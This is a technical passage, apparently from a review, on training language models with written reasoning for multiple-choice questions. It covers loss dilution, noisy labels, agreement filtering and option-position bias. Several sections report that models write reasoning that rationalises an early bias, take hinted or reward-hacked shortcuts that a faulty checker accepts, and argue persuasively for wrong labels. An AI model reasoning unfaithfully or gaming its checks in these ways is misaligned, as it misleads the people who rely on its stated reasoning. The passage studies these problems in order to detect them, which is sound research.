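Adding the option's text to the target already reduces the letter's share of the loss, as the previous section showed, and adding reasoning reduces it much further. After 200 tokens of reasoning, the letter is 1 of 201 terms, or 0.5%. If the program averages the terms, a letter with a probability of 0.25 gets an upward push of 0.75 on its score when the target is only the letter, and 0.0037 when the letter follows the reasoning. If the program adds the terms, as in the formula in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than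 Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the push stays at 0.75, but the update also depends on the 200 other terms.

A developer can give the letter a weight of $w$, which raises its share of the total weight to $w/(w+200)$. A weight of 50 gives it 20%, and a weight of 200 gives it 50%. Xue and colleagues also raised the letter's share, in a much shorter target, by adding an extra term for it.

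Counting loss terms exaggerates the dilution, because a model can easily predict most words of a reasoning text. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, measured this for Qwen3-8B on mathematical solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. About 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training, and about 75% did afterwards. The tokens with high losses were often words at which the reasoning could change direction, such as "Perhaps" and "Another". If only a quarter of the 200 reasoning tokens contribute much to the loss, the answer letter is diluted by about 50 tokens instead of 200.

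The same experiments are a reason not to judge reasoning targets by their training loss. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached a loss of 0.2 to 0.3. Models trained on solutions to the same problems from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed around 0.6 but did better on new problems. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.5% after training on the gpt-oss solutions and 29.5% after training on DeepSeek-R1's, although every solution in both sets had the right final answer.

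The effect of reasoning targets on a position shortcut has to be inferred. They could weaken it, because once the text has named an option, the model can predict the letter with near certainty. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, so even an answer key with 75% of its answers at C would teach the model little about which letter to prefer at that point. Most of the remaining loss falls on words about the content.

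But the shortcut could move to the word where the reasoning first settles on an option. If the correct option is listed first in most of the file's questions, the model can learn to generate reasoning that favors the first option, and putting more weight on the final letter would not prevent this. Dilution also weakens the training signal that would correct an existing letter prior, which could still decide the answer whenever the reasoning is inconclusive. Shuffling the options therefore remains useful with reasoning targets. If the assessments follow the printed order, the developer has to reorder them too.

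### How a wrong label becomes an argument

Suppose a clerk has wrongly recorded A for the map question. An answer-only target would contain one wrong letter. A teacher model given the recorded answer could write that drawing the classroom shows whether pupils understand how a plan represents a familiar space. This is a reasonable claim about the exercise, and someone checking the file could easily accept it.

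*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher model. The prompt contains a passage, a question, a candidate answer and the recorded label, with instructions to justify the label in two to five sentences without stating it. It doesn't include an option to disagree with the label.

Strong models can write such arguments for answers known to be wrong. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) did this to imitate pupils' misconceptions. For each wrong answer to a problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 12 chains of reasoning that could lead to it. A fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model then continued each one, and the study kept those that led to the intended wrong answer. A filter that checks only whether the reasoning fits the answer would therefore accept a well-argued mistake.

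The same limit applies to a weighting method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025). The method calculates separate losses for the reasoning and the answer, and treats a high answer loss as a sign that the reasoning doesn't support the answer. This can catch careless or contradictory reasoning, but a persuasive case for a wrong option would make the recorded letter easy to predict, so its answer loss would be low.

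Telling the teacher the answer may have little effect on its explanation when the answer is right. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared explanations that teachers wrote with and without the label, and found an average semantic similarity of about 92%. But the comparison included only cases in which the teacher reached the recorded label without seeing it. This excluded cases where the teacher disagreed with the label, as a good teacher usually would on a wrongly labelled question.

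### Filtering by agreement

The alternative is to let the teacher answer freely and keep its reasoning only if its answer matches the recorded one. Chen and colleagues describe this filter as common. It removes many wrong labels, but fewer when the teacher tends to give the same wrong answers as the labels.

The table shows what the filter would keep in three cases, given 1,000 four-option questions, 300 of them with wrong labels, and a teacher that answers 800 correctly.

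| The teacher's 200 mistakes | Kept | Wrong answers among those kept | Correct labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the labels, spread over the wrong options | 580 | 20 (3%) | 140 |
| Independent, but always on the same wrong option as a wrong label | 620 | 60 (10%) | 140 |
| All on wrongly labelled questions, with the same wrong option | 900 | 200 (22%) | 0 |

In the best case, the error rate falls from 30% to 3%. In the worst case, the filter keeps 200 of the 300 wrong labels, each now paired with an argument supporting it, and the 90% agreement rate would make the labels look more reliable than they are.

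The 140 discarded labels are correct answers to questions that the teacher got wrong. These questions tend to be the hard ones, and only their labels contain knowledge that the teacher's answers lack. A student trained on the filtered file learns nothing from those labels.

Some pipelines recover these questions by telling the teacher the recorded answer only where its own answer differed. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026) did this to predict whether Chinese workers in flexible jobs would enrol in a pension. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted the recorded outcome for 11,839 people (88.9%), and the study kept its reasoning for those cases. For the other 1,483, the study had the teacher write new reasoning that led to the recorded outcome.

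Having the teacher justify labels it disagrees with keeps the hard cases when the labels are reliable, but when they are noisy, a disproportionate share of those labels are wrong. In the best case from the table, 420 answers disagree with the label, and 280 of those labels are wrong, so two-thirds of the teacher's justifications would argue for wrong answers. A developer would do better to have someone who knows the subject check those questions, since errors are far more common among them than in the file as a whole.

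Trusting the teacher's answer over the label makes the student model worse when the labels are good. In *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025), students did best with some imperfect reasoning in the training data, as long as the final answer always matched the label. Using the teacher's answers instead lowered scores by 3.9 points on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and by 4.0 on questions about dates.

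*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced Medprompt, an early system that combined agreement filtering with option shuffling. It prompted GPT-4 on medical exams without fine-tuning. GPT-4 received each training question with its options in several random orders, and wrote reasoning and an answer for each order. Medprompt discarded every attempt whose answer didn't match the key. For each test question, it added the five most similar training questions to the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning, and took a majority vote over five runs with the options reshuffled.

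Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 81.4% for GPT-4 with five ordinary examples. Adding the reasoning accounted for 3.4 points and the shuffled vote for 2.2, though Nori and colleagues caution that these figures depend on the order in which they added the parts. They did not report the effect of the filter alone, and they acknowledged that faulty reasoning can reach the right answer and pass the filter. The filter would catch very little if GPT-4 saw the correct answer while writing the reasoning. Their description is inconsistent about whether it did, but their prompt template contains only the question and options.

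Shuffling the options would be particularly useful with the careless annotator who marks the first option. If the options stayed in their original order, a teacher that picks A when unsure would agree with this annotator's careless marks. A random order puts the marked option first only a quarter of the time, which removes most of this false agreement.

### Errors inside the reasoning

A correct answer can follow reasoning that contains mistakes. Havrilla and Iyer (2024) tested how much this matters in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*. They used a program to generate worked arithmetic and fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, on 20,000 examples for ten passes.

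They distinguished two kinds of error. Static noise changes digits after the program has finished the calculation, so a wrong digit on one line doesn't affect the next. Dynamic noise changes a digit during the calculation, so every later step builds on the mistake.

With static noise, a model trained on worked solutions learned addition perfectly even when every example had 70% of its digits corrupted, and failed only at 90%. A model trained on the answers alone lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted examples. An answer letter contains no repeated information, but Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a worked solution does, so the model can look back at several earlier steps and rely less on any wrong one.

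Dynamic noise was much more damaging. An intensity above 0.5 destroyed performance on all the tasks. When the task was finding the median of a list, an intensity above 0.3 was enough to stop the model from reliably learning to divide by two. Deleting some of the working could also hurt more than deleting all of it. On addition, accuracy fell to 60% when every example had lost about three-quarters of its lines, but was 91% with no intermediate lines.

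If the distinction carries over from arithmetic to multiple choice, a teacher that argues for a wrong label produces something like dynamic noise, because the whole text supports the mistake. Reasoning that supports C but ends with a miscopied A is closer to static noise, since only the last token is wrong. Training on miscopied letters also teaches the model that its answer need not follow from its reasoning. With 30% of the letters wrong at random, even a perfectly trained model would favour the letter that fits its reasoning by a margin of only 1.95, the same as with an answer-only target. A strong letter prior could therefore override the reasoning.

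Researchers studying longer reasoning have found that models learn a good deal from solutions with wrong final answers. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematical solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and on altered versions of them. They also fine-tuned it on a similar number of solutions that reached the wrong answer. The table gives the average over four sets of mathematics problems.

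| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the content of each step. The last two rows support this, since breaking the order of the steps eliminated the whole benefit of training. The 3.2-point gap between correct and wrong answers is less certain, because most of it comes from the AIME 2024 competition, where 10 percentage points amount to three problems.

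Yu and colleagues made a larger comparison. They had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained models on one set or the other. On mathematics tests, models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. The results on MMLU-Pro were similar:

| Model | Before training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
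|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.1% | 35.3% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.1% | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.9% | 42.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 50.6% | 48.7% |

The models also did not simply memorise the wrong answers. After three passes over wrong solutions only, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%. Yu and colleagues argue that this training mainly teaches general methods, such as breaking a problem into parts, and that a solution with an error in one step still mostly shows those methods. However, the sets of correct and wrong solutions differ in more than correctness, because more of the wrong solutions come from hard problems.

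In one experiment in *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), training on wrong solutions helped much less than training on correct ones. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The untrained models scored close to zero. Three models reached 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions, but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. On school competition mathematics, however, a stronger model's solutions, whether correct or wrong, worked better as training data than correct solutions written by people. Chandra and colleagues think this is partly because the model-written text was closer to what the trained models would have written themselves.

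Wrong labels can still do harm despite these results. The wrong solutions in all three studies came from real attempts to solve the problem, and many of their steps were often sound. Sixteen attempts at a free-answer problem can also fail in different ways and support different wrong answers. But a teacher model prompted to justify a wrong multiple-choice label produces an argument for the same wrong option every time, so generating more versions only repeats the same error.

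### Fine-tuning that removes the reasoning

Many current models already write reasoning before they answer. Fine-tuning such a model on answers without reasoning can teach it to stop. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured this in four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. (The collapse in the title is the loss of the reasoning text, which is a different failure from position collapse.)

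Twist and colleagues trained the models with LoRA for three passes over chemistry questions. The targets contained a short explanation and an answer, but nothing in the separate block where these models normally reason. Some runs left the block empty and others omitted it. The researchers then counted how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty reasoning block.

On new chemistry questions, the rate fell to 0% for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B in both formats, though their accuracy rose to 50–57%. Llama-R1-8B's rate fell to 0% when the targets omitted the block, but the model kept reasoning on 71% of questions when the targets included an empty one. Olmo-3-7B's rate ended at about 60% in both formats, mostly because the model left its reasoning unfinished.

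The loss carried over to other subjects. After training in its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote valid reasoning on only 60% of GSM8K arithmetic problems and answered 80% of all the problems correctly. When it did reason, 98% of its answers were correct. This suggests the model could still do the arithmetic but had become less likely to write out its reasoning, although it may also have skipped the reasoning more often on harder problems.

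Answer-only multiple-choice targets probably carry the same risk. A model that stops reasoning has to choose its letter immediately, so any bias toward particular letters has more influence on questions it could have worked out. This is an inference, since Twist and colleagues did not test option order.

Their remedy is to mask part of the loss. With an empty reasoning block in the target, the loss becomes

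$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t},$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of the empty block and 1 for the tokens that should count. The model still sees the empty block during training, but the loss no longer rewards it for writing one. One version masked only the block, and another masked the prompt as well.

Masking kept the rate of valid reasoning high on arithmetic and programming for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. On chemistry, Llama-R1-8B still produced valid reasoning on 62% of questions with the block masked and 54% with both masked, compared with 0% in its default format. But with masking, Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy peaked at 44% to 47%, lower than with ordinary training. Training on reasoning written by GPT-5 mini raised that peak to 55% and kept Llama-R1-8B's rate of valid reasoning near 100%.

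But training on the teacher's reasoning failed with Olmo-3-7B, which afterwards completed its reasoning on only 22% of arithmetic problems. Each test used 256 questions and two training runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Twist and colleagues point out that a complete block of reasoning may still be wrong or have no effect on the answer.

Masking leaves a mismatch because the model answers after an empty block during training, but is supposed to answer after its own reasoning at test time.

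A more serious mismatch arises when developers include the reasoning in the prompt during training but not at test time. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026) did this in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* with a classifier that sorts messages from an online game into six categories, from harmless to extremist. They used a teacher model to write explanations for 5,000 of the roughly 59,000 training messages and appended each explanation to its message. At test time, the classifier received only the message.

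In the example Karki and colleagues give, the explanation names the correct category. For such messages, the classifier could learn to read the category from the explanation, much as Jia and Wu's models learned to follow the reward notes. The system scored 0.588 on macro F1, which counts every category equally, compared with 0.551 for a simpler classifier trained on the same messages. But the system had two other additions, and Karki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

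A developer who wants quick answers at test time can avoid this mismatch by training the model to generate the reasoning as a separate output. Chen and colleagues describe multi-task training in which the model generates the reasoning under one instruction and the answer under another. The model then answers from the same input in training and in use, although its own reasoning might not support the answer it gives.

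## Whether written reasoning frees the answer from option position

A model that writes reasoning before its answer can compare the options' contents before it produces a letter. If that comparison decides the answer, a letter prior has little effect. But the model may instead favor a position first and then write reasons for the option there.

A model can be prompted to think step by step at test time or trained on written reasoning, and a benefit from one does not guarantee a benefit from the other. Only training changes the model's weights, and it can teach habits such as ending every argument with "the answer is C".

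### Comparing first or leaning first

Written reasoning could stop a letter preference from deciding the answer by widening the margin in favour of the right option. Suppose the content favours the right option over A by 0.7 logits, and the model has a letter preference for A of 1. If it has to answer at once, it answers A. If it first writes reasoning that names the right option's content, the matching letter might then have a probability of 0.99, which is a margin of about 5.7 over each of the other three and too large for a preference of 1 to overturn.

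Reasoning can correct a first guess. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared reasoning models' immediate answers with their answers after reasoning. On a Chinese-language character-counting test, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 99.2%, and QwQ-32B's from 36.8% to 92.6%. However, counting has a procedure that leads to the answer, and that procedure doesn't involve option position.

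*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the question. The study cut off models' reasoning at various points, gave the partial text back to the model and measured the probability of each answer letter on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Accuracy rose as the model received more of the reasoning. Some of the rise near the end may be copying, because the answer often appears in the text before the reasoning ends.

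The sceptical argument is that position can influence the first word that commits the text to an option, and the rest of the text then supports that choice. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026), a study of demographic bias, similarly found that as models reasoned, they became more confident in whichever answer they were already leaning towards. This removed some biases and created others, depending on whether the evidence in the reasoning was biased.

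Position can also change the reasoning itself. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) calls this "thought-shifting" and describes it in long-context reasoning tasks. The paper studies where information appears in a long text, so it makes the same effect plausible for answer options but does not show it.

Both arguments could be true of the same model. The comparison should outweigh an early lean when the question's content clearly favours one option, but on a close question the early lean may determine which option the reasoning supports.

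### Step-by-step prompting on exam questions

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence for a benefit at test time. Their position tests on MMLU included prompts with the sentence "Let's think step by step". The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer. In the last two columns, the prompt also contained five worked examples.

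| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Direct, five examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

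Without examples, reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, and the average gap fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points. With examples, reasoning narrowed it for seven models, and the average fell from 14.5 to 2.9 points. The gap did not narrow for DeepSeek-V3.2 without examples, or for GPT-5.2 in either setting. GPT-5.2's gap nearly quadrupled when the examples contained reasoning.

The benefit was larger with examples partly because adding direct-answer examples had widened the gap considerably for three models, while adding examples with reasoning did not. The direct-answer examples may have had this effect because their answers favoured some letters.

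The improvement may not extend to other languages. With step-by-step prompting, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English but 29.5 in Arabic. Qwen3-30B had a gap of 27.5 points in Japanese, and GPT-5.2 had one of 20.8 in Chinese. The tests used 1,425 questions per language, too many for chance to be the main cause of gaps this large. But Li and colleagues report no direct-answer results for these languages, so the reasoning may have narrowed the gaps or had no effect.

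Li and colleagues also tested "thinking" modes, in which a model writes much longer reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive to position in this mode. DeepSeek-V4 already had a small gap without it, and its accuracy fell slightly with it on. They conclude that thinking models are almost immune to position bias, but that is a broad claim to base on two models from one developer.

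*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports that an older study by Zheng and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting did not meaningfully reduce selection bias. The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, and models that reason badly benefit less from step-by-step prompting.

The form of the reasoning may matter too. *More Bias, Less Bias* (2025) proposes BiasPrompting, which uses written reasons to guide a separate final decision. It made answers from Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma models more consistent across three random orders of the options. Adding ordinary step-by-step reasoning to the final decision usually had little effect on accuracy, but on one test it cut the DeepSeek model's score from 57.5% to 46.1%. Three orders are too few to find every question whose answer depends on option order.

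### When the content does not settle the choice

The clearest evidence against written reasoning as a remedy for position bias comes from a task without right answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They showed each pair in both orders and estimated a position term, $\alpha$, which is the amount by which position alone raises the log-odds of choosing the first portfolio, labelled A.

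They then had four of the models explain their reasoning before choosing. The percentages below, calculated from $\alpha$, are the chances that a model chooses the first of two portfolios it values equally.

| Model | $\alpha$, direct | $\alpha$, with reasoning | Chooses the first, direct | Chooses the first, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 59% | 82% |
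| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 58% | 24% |

The position term, $\alpha$, grew in size for all four models when they reasoned first. Part of this growth could mean that reasoning made every choice more decisive, because the scale parameter $\kappa$, which measures how strongly a difference in value affects the log-odds, also rose for all four. But even after dividing $\alpha$ by $\kappa$, position was 1.6 to 3.2 times as influential, relative to content, as it was without reasoning. This comparison is approximate because the models' estimated attitudes to risk also changed.

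The sign reversal for Qwen3 8B is weaker evidence. Without reasoning, the model's position term went from 0.30 to about −0.99 when Buchanan and Foster drew the portfolio pairs at random instead of using their main selection. Its position preference evidently depends on which pairs it is given, so the reversal may have little to do with reasoning.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasons may rationalise the position preference. The sceptical argument predicts this result, since a slight initial preference would grow strong as the model writes reasons for it. But Buchanan and Foster measured the final choice, not how the preference developed, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

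In their direct-answer tests, position decided more choices when the options were closer in value. They presented each pair in both orders and took position to have decided the choice if the model picked the same position both times. Across seven models, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the portfolios were equal according to the model's estimated preferences.

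Reasoning models that act as judges show a similar difference between tasks. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that they favoured the last option, but that position affected them much less on factual questions than on questions about human preferences. The study suggests that these models treat later options as more considered because they learned from examples that put reasoning before the conclusion. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the options also affected their judgments. However, DeepSeek-V3, which the study does not class as a reasoning model, behaved similarly, so training on long reasoning can't be the whole cause.

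More reasoning did not reliably help with other biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models on a range of cognitive biases, with reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Reasoning models showed no less bias than their non-reasoning counterparts in any of the four model families, and no model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned for longer.

### Shuffling the options while the reasoning stays fixed

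Training on written reasoning adds a different problem, because the reasoning can tie the answer to an option letter. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They used a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and video, which the Video-R1 project had fine-tuned on a dataset with written reasoning.

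The model first wrote reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers then shuffled the options, gave the model its original reasoning and asked for a new answer. They counted how often the two answers agreed, and repeated the test after further training with reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO rewarded correct answers, and their own method, ACRE, also rewarded consistency.

| Training | TempCompass | MMVU | VideoMME |
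|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 5.9% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| Written reasoning, then GRPO | 10.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| Written reasoning, then ACRE | 17.3% | 74.6% | 29.6% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the low rates to reasoning that ends with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". If shuffling moves the chosen option from C to A, the old reasoning now names the wrong letter. A model that copies the letter changes its answer to whatever now stands at C. (Their formula doesn't specify whether it compares letters or contents, but the explanation only works for contents, because a model that always copied C would otherwise agree with itself every time.)

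This makes the test hard to interpret as a measure of position bias. The table below shows three hypothetical models on four-option questions, with the options shuffled so that every order is equally likely.

| Model | Accuracy gap when it reasons afresh for each order | Same content when its old reasoning stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and copies the letter at the end of its reasoning | 0 points | 25% |
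| Always right, with reasoning that names only the content | 0 points | 100% |
| Always answers A, whatever it has written | 100 points | 25% |

The test can't distinguish a perfect model that always follows its own reasoning from a completely collapsed one. In ordinary use, a model sees the options in one order and writes its reasoning for that order, so the two never conflict. The fine-tuned model still scored 69.2% on TempCompass, for example, close to the original model's 70.8%.

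The rates of 5.9% and 12.5% are below the 25% that either copying model would get from a random shuffle of four options, so the shuffle may have nearly always moved the chosen option. Huang and colleagues also say that training on reasoning made consistency collapse, but they give no rate for the model before that training, so the size of any drop is unknown.

The test shows whether the reasoning identifies an option clearly enough for the model to find it at a different position in the list. This matters when a developer shuffles training options without rewriting the reasoning.

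The gains from GRPO are ambiguous for the same reason. Agreement under shuffling rose, but a model that relies less on its reasoning would also copy fewer outdated letters. There is some sign that this happened. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, the model's answer matched its reasoning on 82.3% of MMVU questions before GRPO and 79.7% after. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the figure fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. The drops are small, and human checks on 50 examples from each test differed by only two or three examples.

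ACRE raised both measures. During training, it shuffles the options after each reply and has the model answer again using the same reasoning. The reply gets the full bonus only if both answers choose the same option and match the answer key. A model can earn this bonus more often by writing reasoning that refers to the content. Average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with GRPO on video questions and 1.5 points higher on mathematics.

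ACRE's bonus still depends on the answer key, so if the key is wrong, ACRE would reward reasoning that leads to the same wrong answer in both option orders. Huang and colleagues did not test wrong labels.

### Whether the answer follows from the text

Written reasoning can remove position bias only if it affects the answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by editing medical exam questions. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute condition and chose the same drug.

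When researchers edited clinical details or a patient's age or sex, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the new wording and whether its answer changed. Across the eleven models whose reasoning they could read, neither happened in an average of 72.9% of cases. The rate ranged from 26% for Meditron-7B to 96% for BioMistral-7B, and was 51% for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

An unchanged answer is often the right response to an edited question. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The reasoning often failed to mention the edit, which is more telling than the unchanged answers, although a good argument can also omit a detail that doesn't matter.

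Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the reasoning or left it out, which suggests that the text had little influence. In the corruption test, though, the model could still see the question and may have solved it again. Xu and colleagues never reordered the options, so their results don't measure position bias. But if the text has no effect on the answer, a letter preference that exists without reasoning should remain when the model writes out its reasoning.

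*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena et al., 2026) describes a sharp change from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within one step and well before the reasoning ends. Later steps hardly change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% on average with little effect on performance. An early stable answer isn't necessarily a shortcut, since an easy question may need only a few steps.

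Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, detected shortcuts by checking whether a model commits to an answer early. Their detector, ConfLens, measures how concentrated the model's probabilities for its next answer token are after each reasoning step. The score is the area under the curve of these measurements, so a model that is confident from the start gets a high score.

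The researchers tested the detector on mathematics and code, with three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct. In the second, they trained the model on questions whose index number was the correct answer. In the third, they trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted any multiple of five. They counted a reply as a shortcut if it passed only while the hint or the fault was present.

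For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, the detector scored a shortcut reply higher than a faithful one in about 78% of pairs with the professor's hint and 87% with the index number, compared with 50% expected by chance. On code, it did so in 64% and 77% of pairs. GPT-4o, which read the reasoning, identified the shortcuts less accurately than the detector because the text often looked sound.

This detector may not find a letter preference. Zhang and colleagues measure concentration by entropy, which is 1.39 when four letters are equally probable. A preference of 1 logit for A lowers it only to 1.27, although this is enough to decide every question where the model has no content signal. A preference of 4 logits lowers it to 0.26, which the detector could pick up. To test for position effects, a developer would do better to pause the reasoning early under several option orders and check whether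 the leading answer keeps the same position or the same content.

### Training models to give reasons

Training a model to explain its answers might teach it to use better evidence, even if reasoning at test time doesn't always help. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this by fine-tuning models of several sizes to write explanations along with their answers. This could make the models less dependent on spurious cues when training data were scarce, but tended to make them more dependent when data were plentiful. The effect also varied with the model and the content of the explanations.

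Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, went further and rewarded a generative reward model for giving the right reasons. Such models write their reasons and then pick the better of two responses. Developers use these verdicts to train other models, so a reward model that favors style over substance can pass that preference on.

In one example, two OpenAI models compared sets of advertisements for an app called Tips. Both chose the set the human expert preferred, so an ordinary accuracy test would score them equally. The smaller model, o3-mini, cited the chosen set's emojis and clear labels, and matched none of the expert's four reasons. The larger o3 counted characters and pointed out that the other set never named the app. It matched three of the four.

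Wang and colleagues trained their judge on comparisons for which human annotators had written reasons. GPT-5 split these into separate points, and a language model matched them one to one with the judge's own list. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, h_k,$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, $H$ is the number of human reasons, $h_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$th reason matches one of them, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If a judge has the right verdict and matches three of four human reasons with its first, second and fourth points, its reward is $(1 + 1 + 0.75)/4 = 0.69$.

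The judge recovered 37% of human reasons, up from 25%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered that share. It also beat a judge trained only on verdicts by 3% on RM-Bench and 7% on JudgeBench, which test the ability to pick the better response.

These results suggest that the trained judge relied less on style, but they don't prove it. A model could learn to list the reasons people usually give while still choosing the response with better formatting. The formula also doesn't penalize extra reasons after the last match, so a judge could add weak ones at the end. Removing the emojis or swapping the two responses would test more directly what the verdict depends on.

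When noise makes the recorded verdict wrong, a judge that disagrees with it gets no reward, however good its reasons are. A judge that agrees with it gets a high reward only if it also reproduces the annotator's reasons. A careless annotator who always prefers the first response may give reasons too vague to match, in which case the judge would learn little from the wrong verdict. But if the annotator argues well for a wrong verdict, the judge would learn both the verdict and the argument.

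### Why the results differ

Reasoning can find the answer to most exam questions but not to a choice between equally attractive portfolios, which probably explains much of the contrast between Li and colleagues' results and those of Buchanan and Foster. A position preference of 2.1, like Gemma's after reasoning, can decide a choice only when the options differ by less than that.

A model's strength also affects whether reasoning helps, but weaker models do not always gain less. All four models whose position term grew had between 8 and 9 billion parameters, and small models are more likely to reason badly. Yet the smallest model in Li and colleagues' test, Qwen3-1.7B, gained the most from reasoning, partly because it started with the widest gap. Qwen3 8B appeared in both studies. Reasoning narrowed its position gap on MMLU from 6.6 to 5.0 points, but its portfolio choices still depended on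 option position when it reasoned, so the task must account for at least part of the difference.

The length of the reasoning is a poor guide to its value. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their estimates, found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models. But the models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold they disfavoured, so the estimate was influencing the length. The study therefore cautions against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. Comparing long and short replies to multiple-choice questions would have the same problem, because hard questions produce longer reasoning and also give a letter preference more influence on the answer.

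The method of reading the answer can affect the result. In their tests with step-by-step reasoning, Ok and colleagues took the last explicit answer, or the last valid letter if there was none. If a reply contained no valid answer, they dropped the question for that model and benchmark. Dropping these questions keeps unreadable replies from being counted as changed answers, but it can hide a problem if some option orders make the model more likely to ramble or stop early. Such failures can depend on position, as they did for Llama in Labruna and colleagues' tests. A tester who compares direct answers with reasoning should therefore report the share of unreadable replies for each position along with the accuracy.
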